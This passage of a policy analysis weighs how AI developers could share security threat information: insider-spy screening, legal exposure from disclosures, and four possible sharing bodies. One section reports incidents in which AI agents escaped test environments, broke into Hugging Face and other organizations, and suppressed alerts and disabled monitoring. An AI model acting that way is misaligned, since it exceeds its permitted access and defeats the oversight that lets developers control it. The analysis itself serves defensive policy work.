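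Sharing the name of a suspected employee is much harder to justify. Suppose the members together employ 10,000 people, of whom ten are spies, and a screening system flags 90 percent of the spies and 1 percent of everybody else. It will flag nine spies and about 100 innocent people. If the companies exchanged those names, the innocent people might be unable to get a job at any leading developer and never learn why. The companies could face claims under privacy, defamation and employment law, and an agreement not to hire someone could also violate antitrust law.

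Shared warnings can also cast suspicion on people because of their nationality. Prosecutors later alleged that the engineer had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official had bought tickets for his wife and son to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Companies would reasonably want to know whether a foreign government was recruiting their staff. But a vague warning about Saudi involvement could lead managers to suspect every Saudi employee, which would be unfair and could amount to illegal discrimination. The FBI can investigate a foreign contact and warn a particular company, which a competitor mostly cannot do.

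ND-ISAC's insider threat group concentrates on risks rather than particular people, a rule that seems workable for AI developers too. They could share methods, warning signs and precautions immediately, but leave suspects' names to investigators. Vetting new employees needs a separate process with its own legal safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists vetting for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities among the areas where companies and government should work together.

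### California's suit and the fear of disclosure

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards.

California used OpenAI's own disclosures against it in a lawsuit. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general cited an October announcement by OpenAI that its agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report in which the company found that more capable models were harder to supervise. A company's lawyer could conclude that publishing less is safer.

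But California also accuses OpenAI of saying too little, so silence would probably not have protected the company. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state alleges that OpenAI then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas mostly with public material. A coalition of 15 states has separately demanded transparency (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). OpenAI cites its published reports as evidence of good faith and says that every major AI lab has identified the same problem.

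The fines alone are unlikely to deter a large developer. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by one defendant, the total would be $200,000, though the court could count them differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices and change how it operates, which could cost far more.

A warning to other developers could have helped them, but at some legal risk to OpenAI. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ignored obvious signs that its agents had escaped. If OpenAI had noticed such signs and told its peers, they could have checked whether their own test environments were cut off from the internet. That same July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organizations in three incidents during tests. An early warning from either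 company might have helped the other. In court, however, OpenAI's warning would have shown that it knew about the danger before the attack.

As with contractors, a confidentiality agreement would not keep a developer's message to its peers out of court. According to Stelling and colleagues, California law also allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published safety policy, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a developer told its peers that it had skipped a promised test, the message might be used as evidence of a violation.

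Lawmakers could bar investigators from using a company's prompt warning to its peers as proof of guilt, while still letting them demand test records and question employees. This would encourage companies to report close calls, but it would sometimes deprive a court of a revealing admission. This protection should not replace a duty to tell the authorities about serious incidents or to notify victims such as Hugging Face. The defense rules already keep such duties separate from voluntary sharing.

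It is too early to tell whether developers will share less because of the suit. The Frontier Model Forum had already warned in May that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties or lawsuits.

### Four places to share

Developers could share threat information through a new government-sponsored body, a new independent institution, a larger Frontier Model Forum or ND-ISAC. None of the new bodies has published rules, so parts of the comparison describe how they would probably work.

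| Design | Who admits members | Who sees the source's name | What reaches the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body established by Homeland Security | The department, or a board under rules it approves | Undecided; officials might see names that other companies do not | Threat information, with intelligence coming back |
| Independent professional institution | Its board | Staff only, or members too, depending on its rules | What the source agrees to release |
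| Expanded Frontier Model Forum | The Forum, though it does not say who makes the decision | Not public | Undecided; the present agreement covers companies |
| ND-ISAC | ND-ISAC, through steps it does not publish | Generally all members | Reports marked Amber or Red stay with members; contracts may require separate reports |

Banerjee and Aarne recommend the Homeland Security option, an AI-ISAC through which developers and national security agencies would exchange intelligence. It could also include data center operators, since they run the machines that hold the model weights and an intruder at one operator might threaten several developers. Government agencies may recognize a foreign attacker that none of the companies could identify. Homeland Security could also admit small developers that larger rivals would rather exclude.

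The same closeness to government is the main drawback. A developer that reports an agent's escape might worry that officials will pass the report to a regulator. Political support can also disappear, as it did for CIPAC. If Homeland Security creates an AI-ISAC, it would be safer to let members elect the board and own the records, as ND-ISAC's members do, so that the exchange could survive without the department.

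An independent institution would have its own analysts, who could check reports, remove names and track who contributes. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank priorities for AI security. Building dedicated, trusted systems for sharing information and incident reports ranked second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Some of the researchers work for AI security companies that could profit from several of the paper's recommendations, but they do not list this recommendation among those. The ranking supports building such systems, but it does not show that a new institution would do better than the Forum.

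If six developers split the cost of an organization that spent as much as ND-ISAC did in 2024, each would owe about $360,000 a year, so money would not be a serious obstacle. Trust would be harder to establish because a new institution, unlike DSIE, would have to persuade busy security teams to start sharing information with people they did not know.

The Forum is the easiest place to build on for sharing information about jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities because it already has working relationships and a signed agreement. But its members would gain an advantage if they could deny warnings to a competitor. The Forum could reduce that risk by publishing its admission decisions and sending urgent warnings to developers that are not members. If it grew from six companies to 20, the number of pairs of members would rise from 15 to 190, so it would probably need a small group for the most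 sensitive discussions.

An AI developer with a Pentagon contract should qualify for ND-ISAC under its broad membership rule. It could join now and learn from contractors that have faced foreign spies for two decades. ND-ISAC would be a poor place to share jailbreaks, because most members do not train models and could do little with the information. Some members might also be the developer's customers, and the developer might not want them to know about every weakness in a product they were considering.

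ND-ISAC would have been a much better fit for a warning about the software that exposed Anthropic. Defense companies also buy ordinary business software, and the affected products might have had more users among them than among the Forum's five other members. A developer that belonged to both groups could post its own warning in each, but it would need the source's permission to pass anyone else's Amber report from ND-ISAC to the Forum.
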